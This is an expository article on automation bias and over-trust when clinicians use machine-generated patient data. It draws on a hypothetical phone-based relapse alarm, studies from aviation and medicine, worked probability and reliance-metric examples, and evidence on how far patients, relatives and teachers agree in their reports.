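# Automation bias and over-trust in clinical decision support based on machine-generated patient data

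## Machine-generated patient data and the meaning of over-trust

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice for making decisions. Some of this software only retrieves what a person has entered, such as an allergy or a current prescription. Other software produces machine indicators, which are statements about the patient that no person made, such as a risk score computed from the medical record, a mood estimate from a phone, or a diagnosis from a language model. Clinicians sometimes give machine indicators more weight than they deserve. The best-known explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of seeking and weighing other information.

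In a hypothetical but ordinary consultation, a psychiatrist sees a 34-year-old woman four months after an episode of depression. She says she is well, is sleeping and eating, and has plans for the weekend. But the psychiatrist's dashboard, which uses data from an app on her phone, shows an amber flag labelled "raised risk of relapse". For ten days the phone has hardly left her flat, and its screen has been on between two and four in the morning. She may be hiding a relapse or not have noticed it, or she may have sprained an ankle and be watching films at night because it hurts. The flag would look the same in either case, and the psychiatrist has a fifteen-minute appointment to work out which is true.

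A call to the patient's sister might settle the matter. An informant is a person who reports on a patient's state, either the patient or someone who knows the patient, so the patient and her sister are both informants. Collateral information is information about the patient from any source other than the patient's own account in the consultation, so it includes both the sister's view and the phone data. The psychiatrist can ask the sister what she saw, when she saw it, and whether anything else might explain it, but cannot ask the dashboard these questions.

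### Four kinds of machine indicator

Software calculates a score from the diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, prescriptions and past admissions in a patient's medical record. The score is the probability of an event, such as the patient deteriorating on the ward or returning within a month. Much of the data in the record reflects what clinicians did. A blood test appears there because somebody was worried enough to order it, so a high score may partly reflect a clinician's earlier suspicion.

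The psychiatrist's amber flag comes from digital phenotyping, which infers a person's health or behaviour from data produced by phones, wearables and online activity. A phone logs location, movement and screen use, often without any action by its owner, and a watch adds heart rate and an estimate of sleep. These data measure behaviour, so a person's state of mind has to be inferred from them, often through many steps.

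Social media indicators come from software that classifies a person's posts by comparing their wording, and sometimes their timing, with posts from people whose diagnosis or questionnaire score the developers knew. But people write posts for an audience, and a song lyric, a joke among friends and a plain statement of despair can use mostly the same words.

The newest kind of machine-generated patient data is text from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text such as a summary of a long record, a draft note from a recorded consultation or a list of possible diagnoses. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026), a commentary that draws partly on evidence from medicine, describes reviews of AI scribes, which draft clinical notes. The reviewers found omitted content, statements attributed to the wrong person and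 subtle fabrications, and no system they evaluated was consistently free of error. A wrong attribution can be serious in psychiatry, where a note may record a mother's drinking as the patient's. LLM text also reads like a letter from a colleague, with no visible sign that it was computed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured language may convey more confidence than the output warrants and so strengthen automation bias, but the studies it identified did not test this directly.

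### From raw trace to clinical decision

Software produces the amber flag in several steps, though the flag looks like a single fact about the patient. An error at any step affects what the psychiatrist sees, and nothing on the screen shows where the error arose.

The phone first records a raw trace of its position, its movement and the times its screen goes on and off. Because this trace describes the phone, it is wrong about the patient from the start if she leaves the phone on a table, lends it to someone or lets the battery run down. Gaps are a particular problem because a phone that has stopped reporting its position can look very much like one that has stopped moving.

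Software then reduces the trace to features, a handful of numbers such as hours at home per day or the longest stretch of the night without screen use. People choose these features, and each choice contains an assumption. Using a long stretch without screen use to represent sleep, for example, is a poor measure for a person who lies awake in the dark or a nurse who works night shifts.

The next step is statistical inference. The developers trained a model on earlier users for whom they had both the features and some measure of depression, often a questionnaire. Many machine indicators therefore depend on informants' reports, which were used to train the model to recognize depression. The model converts this patient's features into a probability, without any information about ankles. It may also have been trained on people quite unlike her. The paper *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical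 safety* warns that a usually reliable system may not "fail safely" on an unfamiliar input. It may keep making confident but wrong predictions, and a busy clinician has no obvious reason to question them.

Somebody has to set the threshold at which a probability becomes a flag, and that choice trades missed relapses against false alarms. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity, the share of relapsing patients who are flagged, but lowers specificity, the share of non-relapsing patients who are not flagged. The chance that a flagged patient is relapsing is a separate measure, the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on how common relapse is among the clinic's patients.

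The display removes further information, since a probability of 0.3 from seven days of usable data and a probability of 0.6 from ten may both appear as amber. Layout also influences clinicians. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), cites an experiment by Berner and colleagues in which clinicians were more likely to follow wrong advice when the screen showed it prominently.

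At the last step, the psychiatrist decides how to respond to the flag. She can raise the dose, bring the next appointment forward, ring the sister, ask about the ten days at home, or ignore the flag because the last five were false alarms. Whatever she does goes into the record. If the phone was wrong and she writes "possible relapse", a record-based score may later count her note as evidence, as if it were an independent clinical observation.

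### Automation bias and complacency

If the patient is well and the psychiatrist raises the dose because of the flag, the psychiatrist makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong automated advice. An omission error means missing something because the automated system did not flag it. For example, a different patient may be relapsing but still make herself go to work each day, so her phone data look normal and no flag appears. If the psychiatrist therefore skips the usual questions about mood and misses the relapse, that is an omission error. Both kinds of error can also occur with generated text. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease consultation, describes a possible commission error in which a clinician starts HIV treatment too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection.

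These terms come from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people monitor a flight with a computer's help. They defined automation bias as the use of automation as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental short cut. Skitka's final report to NASA on the work, *Automation*, describes an experiment that shows both errors. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights on a desktop computer while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of these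 six directives on average, although the researchers had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those who worked alone. But the imperfect aid also introduced errors that hardly occurred without it.

In the experiment, the aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it estimated about 81%. They underestimated the aid and still followed it over instruments that were perfectly accurate. Asking clinicians whether they trust a system may therefore reveal little about how they will behave when using it. Students who made more errors did agree more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task, but this correlation does not show which came first.

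A commission error can also happen in two ways, and Skitka designed later studies to tell them apart. A person may never look at the other evidence, or may look at it and discount it. The psychiatrist might raise the dose without asking why her patient stayed at home, or she might hear about the ankle and raise the dose anyway. More time, or a prompt to ask, could help in the first case but not in the second, where she already has the information and gives it too little weight.

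Complacency, the slack monitoring of a system that usually works, is closely related to automation bias, and researchers have not always distinguished the two. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, affects experts as well as novices, and persists despite simple practice. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch a system's errors at the end of a shift and when the system has a record of good performance. Reliability can therefore reduce vigilance, since a system that fails once a month gives its users little reason to keep checking. Omission errors can arise from complacency or automation bias, and an observer cannot tell which caused them. Commission errors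 are a clearer sign of automation bias, because the user has at least read the advice.

### Over-trust and under-reliance

Automation bias is a tendency in the user, whereas over-trust also depends on the source. A user over-trusts a source when they rely on it more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. The source need not be a machine. For example, a psychiatrist over-trusts a patient's sister by accepting her account without question when she has not visited the patient for a month.

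A wrong decision after wrong advice therefore does not prove over-trust. If an indicator is right in 95 cases out of 100 and nothing in the consultation contradicts it, following it is sensible, even though the decision will be wrong in the other five. To show over-trust, a researcher needs to know how accurate the source was and what else the clinician could have known. The flight experiment made this easy because the gauges were always right. Clinics have no equally reliable source, since patients forget things, play them down and sometimes conceal them. When the patient and the phone disagree, the researcher cannot simply assume the patient is right and judge the phone by that.

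Under-reliance, the opposite failure, is rejecting or ignoring a source when following it would have improved the decision. Goddard observes that researchers have studied under-reliance far more than over-reliance, and that clinicians routinely disable or ignore alarms, for reasons that include unsuitable content and unwelcome interruptions. The same person can show both failures within a few hours. Any remedy that only makes clinicians more suspicious of software will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

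### The first systematic review in medicine

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) applied the idea to health care in a systematic review, *Automation bias*, and Goddard's thesis gives the details. They kept 74 studies from 13,821 papers, and many of the 74 came from aviation. Only four medical studies were similar enough to pool. In three, physicians read electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a wrong computer interpretation. In the fourth, nurses looked for errors in computer-generated or handwritten orders for children's drug infusions. Participants made the wrong decision in 231 of 427 cases with the wrong computer output and in 172 of 407 without it. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

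In absolute terms, the error rate rose from 42% to 54%. Clinicians got many of these hard cases wrong unaided, so if the groups were comparable, nearly four fifths of the errors in the computer group would have happened anyway. The nursing study also differs from the rest, since a neatly printed order is not quite advice. The effect looks real but moderate, and the evidence is limited, mostly to electrocardiograms. The effect could still matter to patients. In one of the electrocardiogram studies, 17 of 56 residents who saw the wrong reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of 49 who did not.

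In four further studies, clinicians answered a question, consulted a computer system, and answered again. They replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Where the thesis reports changes in both directions, changes to a correct answer were more common. In the study by Friedman and colleagues, physicians gained the right diagnosis in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%. None of the four studies had a control group that reconsidered its answers without a computer, and some people abandon a right answer without any outside influence. In the study with the 11% figure, physicians consulted information resources of their own choosing rather than a machine indicator about a particular patient. Goddard also notes that very few of the medical studies stated how often the system was right. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the clinicians who followed the system were being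 unreasonable.

The two designs also help to separate automation bias from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an early piece of information whatever its source. A colleague's "?relapse" at the top of the notes can anchor a psychiatrist as firmly as an amber flag. In the electrocardiogram experiments, the computer's reading came with the tracing, so physicians who agreed with it may just have been sticking to the first interpretation they saw. In the studies that recorded answers before and after the computer's advice, physicians had already committed to an answer, so anchoring should have discouraged them from switching to the computer's wrong one. Such switches do not prove that the advice was persuasive because it came from a computer, since a confident colleague might have produced just as many. To settle that, an experimenter has to present the same wrong statement at the same moment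 and tell some clinicians that it came from software and others that it came from a person.

Researchers now study the problem in several ways. Accuracy studies compare machine indicators and human informants with a reference diagnosis. In experiments, researchers plant wrong advice in real scans and tracings or in vignettes (written patient cases), and some of these experiments vary only the supposed source of the advice. Trials and interviews involve clinicians who receive their patients' phone or social media data, while observational studies record what clinicians do with scores and alerts in routine care. Other experiments test safeguards.

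## How to tell justified reliance from over-trust

A psychiatrist who agrees with the amber flag may be deferring to it, or may have reached the same view by talking to the patient. Agreement is not a fault in itself, since a clinician who never agreed with a fairly accurate tool would serve patients badly. Some arithmetic helps to show when the evidence supports relying on the tool. The psychiatrist can calculate how far one alarm should change her mind, and a researcher can calculate whether clinicians gained or lost by following advice over many cases.

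### What one alarm is worth

*Anomaly detection to predict relapse risk in schizophrenia* (Henson, D'Mello and colleagues, 2021) reported a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 75% for smartphone data. Suppose a clinic uses a relapse alarm with this accuracy on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are relapsing. The alarm would go off for about 45 of the 50 (89%) and for about 237 of the 950 who are well (25%). Only 45 of the 282 alarms would be correct, which is a positive predictive value of about 16%.

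A psychiatrist who treats every alarm as a relapse will be wrong five times out of six. Ignoring the alarms would also be a mistake, because a patient's chance of relapse is 16% after an alarm, compared with 5% before it. That difference may justify a phone call, but hardly a higher dose. The psychiatrist over-trusts the alarm if she takes the 89% to be the chance that this patient is relapsing.

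The absence of an alarm is more informative than it looks, since only five or six of the about 718 patients without one are relapsing (less than 1%). But 95% of patients were well to begin with, so the absence of an alarm raises the chance that a patient is well only to just over 99%. An omission error would harm the five or six who are relapsing.

These values hold only for a clinic where 5% of patients are relapsing. Henson and colleagues' positive predictive value was 60%, because about three in ten of their participants relapsed. In a later smartphone study, only 13 of 188 anomalies (6.9%) preceded or accompanied a relapse, according to the systematic review *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*. The 6.9% is a share of anomalies, not patients, so it is not directly comparable with the 16%, but it suggests that the 16% is not too pessimistic.

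### Adding a relative's report

The psychiatrist now rings the patient's sister, who is worried. Her report is easier to combine with the alarm using odds. Before any evidence, the odds of relapse are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often that evidence turns up in relapsing patients than in well ones. The alarm's ratio is 89% divided by 25%, or 3.56. Suppose relatives worry about 60% of relapsing patients and 20% of well ones, so the ratio for a worried relative is 3.

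odds after both = (1/19) × 3.56 × 3 = 0.56, a probability of about 36%

The sister's worry alone would have raised the probability to only about 14%. Two weak sources together can therefore justify a response that neither would justify alone.

But the multiplication is valid only if the sources are independent among well patients and also among relapsing ones, meaning that within each group relatives are as likely to worry when the alarm has gone off as when it has not. The sprained ankle breaks this condition because it keeps the patient at home, which sets off the alarm, and away from Sunday lunch, which worries her sister. Suppose that relatives worry about 40% of the well patients who have an alarm, instead of 20%, and still worry about 60% of the relapsing ones. The likelihood ratio of the sister's report then falls from 3 to 1.5, and the final probability is about 22% instead of 36%.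 If the sister is worried only because the patient showed her the alert, her report adds no information and the probability stays at 16%.

Such overlap can be hard to notice during a consultation. Henson and colleagues' model used patients' symptom survey answers, call and text logs, movement, and screen use. With such a model, a patient who tells the clinician they feel worse may already have reported it in the app, and if their sister starts calling every evening, those calls appear in the call log.

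A risk score that software computed from the medical record can also lead a clinician to count the same evidence twice. The psychiatrist might read the chart and raise her estimate of the risk from 5% to 16%, then see a high score that software derived from the same chart. If she treats the score as new evidence of equal strength, she will raise her estimate to 40%, although she has learned nothing new about the patient. The score may still be useful, since software may weigh a long chart better than a tired reader or use entries that she skipped. In that case she should move her estimate towards the score rather than count it as separate evidence.

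### How a gain can hide losses

It takes many cases to tell whether clinicians rely on a tool sensibly. Suppose a clinician answers the same yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient will relapse, for 100 patients, once before seeing the tool's advice and once after. Her first answer and the tool's are both right in 70 cases and both wrong in 5. Only hers is right in 10, and only the tool's is right in 15. When the two answers match, she keeps hers. When they differ, she switches to the tool's answer in 6 of the 10 cases where she was right and in 9 of the 15 where she was wrong.

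| Her first answer | Tool's advice | Her final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 70 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |

Her accuracy rises from 80 to 83, but in most of the cases where she was right and the software was wrong, she has switched to the software's answer. Those are the cases for which a hospital wants a clinician to check the software. If a trial reported only the rise in accuracy, the tool would look like a modest success and this loss would be hidden.

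How often she agrees with the tool would not reveal the loss either. Her final answer matches the tool's in 90 cases, but her initial answer, given before she saw any advice, already matched in 75. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis note that neither measure shows whether people were right to agree or to change their answer.

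Two switching rates are more useful. The clinician switched to the tool's answer in 9 of the 15 cases where she was initially wrong and the tool was right, and in 6 of the 10 where she was initially right and the tool was wrong. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defines two measures based on the same counts. Relative AI reliance is the share of initially wrong answers that a person corrects after correct advice, here 9/15 or 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share of initially right answers that a person keeps after wrong advice, here 4/10 or 40%. A perfect judge of advice would score 100% on both. The measures leave out the 75 cases of initial agreement because those cases don't show whether the clinician relied on the tool or on herself.

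In the example both switching rates are 60%. The clinician followed the tool as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so she would have done as well by switching at random in 60% of the disagreements. Her accuracy rose only because the tool was right in 15 of the 25 disagreements. Had it been right in only 10, the same behaviour would have left her with three fewer correct cases instead of three more. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, make the general point that accuracy can rise because people follow a mostly correct system more often, without getting any better at spotting its errors.

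Reading relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance alone can mislead researchers. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, before and after AI advice. Among those who saw the advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. This means they switched to correct advice 30% of the time and to wrong advice 28% of the time, so they seem mostly to have stuck with their first answers, whatever the advice. Schemmer and colleagues instead read the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

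The choice of denominator also matters. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and later with AI. Wrong AI output overturned a correct first judgement in 7% of assisted assessments, within the 6% to 11% range in the studies that Goddard and colleagues reviewed. In the example above, the corresponding figure is 6% of all cases, but 60% of those in which the first judgement was correct and the AI was wrong.

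For estimates on a scale, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first estimate. A psychiatrist who first puts the risk of relapse at 10%, sees a score of 50% and settles on 30% has given the score a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, and that 0.5 would generally be rational if the advice is independent and well intentioned. This also requires the two sources to be about equally accurate. If the score only restates information from a chart that the psychiatrist has already read, a weight of 0.5 may be far too high.

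### Whether the clinician in the example over-trusted the tool

Most researchers call reliance appropriate when people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this definition can lead to contradictions, as the example shows. The clinician ended with 83 correct answers, while the tool alone would have had 85, which suggests she relied on it too little. But 11 of her 17 final errors matched wrong advice and only 6 came from rejecting correct advice, which suggests she relied on it too much.

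Schemmer and colleagues avoid the contradiction with a demanding standard, under which reliance is appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. The clinician fails this standard because she scores 83 with the tool, while the tool alone scores 85. She would fail even if she followed the tool every time, since she would then only match its score.

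Guo and colleagues instead define reliance as the probability that the clinician follows the AI when they disagree, which here is 15 out of 25, or 60%. They compare this with the reliance of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. A clinician can fall short of this ideal by following the AI too often or too rarely overall, or by following it in the wrong cases.

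The ideal decision-maker's choices depend on whether the cases contain clues to who is right. If every disagreement contains one, like the ankle, the ideal decision-maker would follow the tool in exactly the 15 cases where it was right and get 95 cases right. The clinician also followed it 15 times, so she relied on it the right amount, but she got 12 fewer right purely because she chose the wrong occasions. If the cases contain no clues, the best policy is always to follow the more accurate source, here the tool, which gets 85 right. By that standard, the clinician followed the tool too rarely and got 2 fewer right as a result.

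The verdict on the same 100 decisions therefore depends on whether the clinician had the clues she needed to see that the tool was wrong. If she did, she over-trusted it in the six cases where she abandoned a right answer. Otherwise, following it in those cases was reasonable but unlucky. Real consultations fall somewhere between these extremes, and switching rates alone are not enough to determine where.

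### Why people rely too much

Checking takes effort, and an answer already on the screen makes that effort seem unnecessary. Raees and Papangelis describe an account in which people weigh the effort of checking against the value of being right. On this account, people should take more care over an email to their boss than over judging the mood of a tweet. If saving effort is the main cause of over-trust, errors should be more common when checking is laborious, and less common when it is quick or the stakes are high. We should also find that people who made errors had not opened the contrary evidence.

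*Automation bias and verification complexity*, a systematic review (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), found automation bias even in people with only one task, typically a diagnosis whose automated answer was complicated to verify. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites research in which people who checked more, for example by viewing drug references, made fewer commission errors.

But the same article also describes "looking-but-not-seeing", in which people opened enough information to see that the automation was wrong and followed it anyway. This suggests misplaced attention rather than saved effort, since these people did look. If misplaced attention is the cause, errors should increase when other tasks compete for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern for complacency, although Lyell and Coiera's single-task results show that competing tasks are not necessary. People should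 also miss more failures as a tool becomes more reliable, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that highly accurate automation increases automation bias. That increase needs careful interpretation, because relying more on a better tool is partly justified.

People may also defer because they believe the software's output is more reliable than their own judgment. If so, a wrong statement should persuade more people when it is attributed to software than when it is attributed to a colleague, and people who doubt their own skill should defer most. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists with more experience, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI. Knowing a tool's weaknesses should also reduce deference. In an experiment with an automated aid for detecting mines, *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people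 who did not know the aid's false-alarm rate became more willing to report a mine themselves when the aid gave many false alarms. People who knew the rate hardly changed. Perceived authority cannot fully explain deference, because Skitka's students underestimated their aid and still followed its wrong directives.

The remaining account is that people treat the software as a colleague who shares the responsibility. If so, they should make fewer errors when one person has to answer for the result, and more when several people share the task. *Check the box!*, an article on AI in hiring, cites flight simulations in which people held responsible for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. This supports the account only weakly, because people who must answer for a result also have a reason to try harder. The same article reports that crews were as prone to automation bias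 as people working alone. If shared responsibility were a strong cause, crews should have done worse, unless having a second person to catch errors offset the effect.

### What a study has to record

A study of over-trust needs to record what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. In the example, 11 wrong final answers match wrong advice, but the advice caused only 6 of them. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments asked participants for an answer before showing them the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out, however, that people may anchor on their first answer, and that in many real settings nobody makes an independent judgement before seeing the software's advice. Such experiments may therefore understate how much clinicians defer in practice. Researchers can instead assign some clinicians at random to work without advice. This avoids the anchoring, but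 it measures only the net effect, which in the example is a gain of three cases after subtracting the six losses.

The study also needs a measure of the true outcome that depends on neither the clinician nor the tool, which is hard to obtain for relapse. Henson and colleagues counted an increase in the level of care as one sign of relapse. In a study where psychiatrists could see the alarms, a false alarm that led a psychiatrist to increase care would be counted as correct under that definition.

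To tell justified reliance from over-trust, a study must give participants both right and wrong advice. If all the advice is wrong, someone who follows everything looks the same as someone who follows most advice for good reasons, and if all of it is right, nobody can over-trust. Separating responses to right and wrong advice can also show whether a rise in appropriate reliance reflects better judgment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). The researchers found no evidence that explanations helped participants tell right advice from wrong.

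The proportion of wrong advice also matters, as does what participants know about it. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate overall, but they selected reviews so that half of its advice in the experiment was wrong, and they did not tell participants how accurate it was. Anyone who guessed 86% would have had good reason to follow the AI, but would have been scored as over-reliant for doing so. Researchers therefore have to record what participants had reason to believe about the tool's accuracy.

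Finally, a study's comparison group has to match its claim. To measure the effect of the advice itself, a study needs some participants who answer twice without it. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists made estimates without advice and then with it two weeks later, but they never made a second unaided estimate, so ordinary inconsistency may account for part of the 7%. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies reported whether automation bias was statistically significant against a control condition. To measure the effect of labeling advice as coming from software, a study needs a group that sees the same advice attributed to a person. Participants should also know enough to catch errors in the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they were novices, who may lack the knowledge that a clinician would use to do so.

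## How reliable human informants are

A patient's own account is too fallible to settle whether the psychiatrist's dashboard is right, and people who know a patient well often contradict the patient and each other. A fair test of a machine indicator has to take into account how reliable human informants are, which depends on what researchers measure.

Agreement is how closely two informants' reports match. Stability is how closely one informant's reports match over a period in which the patient has not changed. Accuracy is how well a report matches an outcome established without using that report. A patient who denies every symptom at every appointment gives perfectly stable reports, even if the symptoms are real, and two sisters who talk every evening may agree completely and both be wrong. Low agreement does not prove that anyone is wrong either. A teacher may accurately report that a boy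 cannot sit still in class, while his mother accurately reports that he spends an hour on a model aeroplane at home.

*Cross-Informant Agreement and Discrepancies in ADHD Assessment During Adolescence* (Giannakopoulos and Prassou, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of agreement between informants: whether they rank patients in a similar order (correlation), how much their ratings differ on average, and whether they agree about who has the diagnosis. If every mother scored her child exactly two points below the teacher's score, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the mothers' scores would put fewer children above a diagnostic threshold.

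### Agreement between informants

Most of the evidence comes from child and adolescent mental health, where researchers question parents, teachers and the young people themselves. Achenbach and colleagues (1987) pooled 119 studies and found a mean correlation of 0.28 between different types of informant, such as a parent and a teacher. The mean was 0.60 between informants of the same type, such as two parents, according to *Whose School Is Safe?*, a study of 63 education systems. *The Validity of the Multi-Informant Approach* (De Los Reyes, Augenstein and colleagues, 2015) pooled 341 later studies and again found a mean correlation of 0.28 between different types of informant. The correlation was 0.30 for externalising problems, such as aggression, and 0.25 for internalising problems, such as anxiety and depression, which are harder to see.

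A correlation of 0.28 is weak, since one informant's scores account for only about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the other's. If a teacher and a parent each pick out the 10% of children with the highest scores, and the scores follow bell curves, the parent will pick only about 21% of the children the teacher picked, compared with 10% by chance. A machine indicator that correlates at 0.28 with young patients' questionnaires matches those questionnaires about as well as another person's ratings typically would.

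The same example helps to explain a finding in *Parent-Youth and Parent-Teacher Agreement on Children's Mental Health Problems in Many Societies*, a summary from ASEBA, which publishes a widely used set of questionnaires. Informants agree less about which children have high problem scores than about which are in the normal range. In the example, the parent agrees with 91% of the teacher's "normal" classifications, but most of that agreement occurs because most children are in the normal range.

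Random error in the questionnaires explains little of the disagreement. Pedersen, Jozefiak and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of the Brief Problem Monitor (BPM) in children*, found that the internal consistency of parents' and teachers' ratings, meaning how closely the answers to a scale's items correlate, ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. If the reliability of both informants' scores is about 0.8, random error would have reduced a true correlation of only 0.35 to the observed 0.28. The rest of the disagreement must come from real differences in what informants see or from biases that a longer questionnaire would not remove.

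Agreement also varies widely around the average. Giannakopoulos and Prassou pooled seven studies of inattention and found a mean correlation of 0.33 between caregivers and adolescents, but they estimate that a similar new study could find a correlation anywhere from -0.07 to 0.64. *Psychological Symptoms in Children with Radioulnar Synostosis*, a small study of children whose forearm bones are fused, found much higher parent-child correlations of 0.80 for total symptoms and 0.84 for anxiety. It warns that the same family circumstances may have shaped both reports, so even this level of agreement does not show that either report is accurate.

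Differences between informants' average ratings matter most near a diagnostic threshold. Martinez, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Diverging perspectives on emerging mental health symptoms*, analysed ratings of 11,832 young people aged 9 to 14 in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, a large American cohort. The young people rated their own symptoms higher than caregivers or teachers did. On a 12-point scale of internalising symptoms, their mean was 1.86, compared with 1.46 for caregivers and 1.54 for teachers. Although these differences are small, 3.09% of the young people would have met a threshold of 8 points on their own report, compared with 1.51% on their caregiver's. Nobody had diagnosed them independently, so the analysis cannot show which figure is more accurate.

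In adults, agreement can be higher. Krejčí, Matušková and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing self and informant perspectives on neuropsychiatric symptoms in older adults*, studied 127 patients at a Czech memory clinic and 26 healthy volunteers. Each participant and a relative, usually a spouse, completed the same checklist of changes in the participant's mood and behaviour. Their scores correlated at 0.55 overall and between 0.23 and 0.53 for particular kinds of symptom. The lowest correlation was for socially inappropriate behaviour, where nearly nine in ten patients scored zero, leaving little variation to correlate.

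### Stability and accuracy

Informants agree with their own earlier ratings more readily than they agree with each other. Pedersen and colleagues report that the longer questionnaires from which theirs derives gave reliable results when informants repeated them 8 to 16 days later. In *From Parent to Child to Parent*, a study of 5,536 families, one parent's ratings of a child at different ages correlated more strongly with each other than with the other parent's ratings. Such stability could mean that a mother consistently notices something the father misses, or that she brings the same bias to every questionnaire. An informant who is asked to spot a relapse also needs to change their answers when the patient changes.

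Accuracy is the least common of the three measures, and the best informant depends on the outcome. Martinez and colleagues cite a study by Cohen and colleagues in which adolescents' own reports were better at detecting a current depressive episode, while caregivers' reports were better at predicting a future one. The reference for current episodes was a diagnostic interview, which would favor self-report if it relied largely on the adolescent's answers. The comparison for future episodes is fairer because neither informant can observe an episode that has not happened yet.

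Krejčí and colleagues compared both sets of ratings with patients' performance on cognitive tests. In 36 statistical models, the relative's rating was significantly related to performance in 10 and the patient's rating in only one. The relationships were weak, and both ratings together explained an average of 6% of the variation. They are also weak evidence of who judges mood better. A husband who watches his wife forget appointments may start to rate her as apathetic, which would tie his ratings to her memory even if she had not lost interest in anything.

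Information from an informant changes how clinicians rate schizophrenia symptoms. The Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS) covers 30 symptoms over the past week, each scored from 1 to 7. *Are informants required to obtain valid ratings* (Nielsen, Kølbæk and colleagues, 2023) compared 77 ratings of 49 patients with and without a questionnaire completed by an informant. The informants were partners, parents, friends, case managers and social workers. Under the scale's instructions, the ratings of 12 symptoms depend partly on an informant, and 10 of these were significantly higher with one. The median total rose from 58 to 63. Among the 28 patients assessed twice, the median improvement was 3 points with an informant and 1.5 without.

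The higher scores suggest that an interview alone misses symptoms. But raters assign the highest score for which a patient meets the criteria, so a second source can raise a score far more easily than lower it. An informant who wrongly reported hostility would raise the total just as an accurate informant would. Nielsen and colleagues had no outside measure of severity to distinguish accurate reports from mistaken ones.

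### Known biases

The memory clinic's checklist covers whether someone's behaviour over the past six months has differed from usual, which is hard for a person with a failing memory to judge. Relatives reported significantly more symptoms in patients with measurable cognitive impairment than in those who only felt their memory was getting worse (7.35 points against 3.95). The patients' own scores did not differ significantly between the two groups (5.94 against 4.79). Poor recall or poor insight could explain this. However, the correlation between patients' and relatives' scores did not differ significantly between the groups, though one might expect a difference if recall were the main problem. A shorter period, such as the week that the PANSS covers, makes recall easier but rules out an informant who has not seen the patient that week.

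Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, can affect people reporting on a patient as well as the patient, who is usually the one suspected of it. In *Parent-adolescent informant discrepancy on the Strengths and Difficulties Questionnaire*, Booth, Moreno-Agostino and Fitzsimons (2023) compared the answers of 6,947 British 17-year-olds with those of their parents. On an item scored from 0 to 2, the adolescents averaged 0.11 for taking things that were not theirs, while their parents gave them an average of 0.04 for stealing. Parents also rated them as kinder and more helpful than they rated themselves. Perhaps the parents wanted to present their families well, or perhaps the adolescents had hidden the thefts from them. The adolescents may also have understated the thefts, since nobody had an independent count.

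Researchers have argued most about how an informant's own distress affects their reports. According to the depression-distortion hypothesis, depressed parents notice and remember more of a child's bad moments and so overstate the child's symptoms. In Martinez and colleagues' data, caregivers whose depression score was one standard deviation higher rated internalising symptoms 0.38 points higher relative to the young person's own rating, and 0.43 points higher relative to the teacher's. But caregivers on average rated these symptoms about 0.4 points lower than the young people did, so the more depressed caregivers agreed more closely with the young people. Booth and colleagues also found a smaller gap when the parent was distressed, and point out that experience of mental illness may make a parent better at recognising it.

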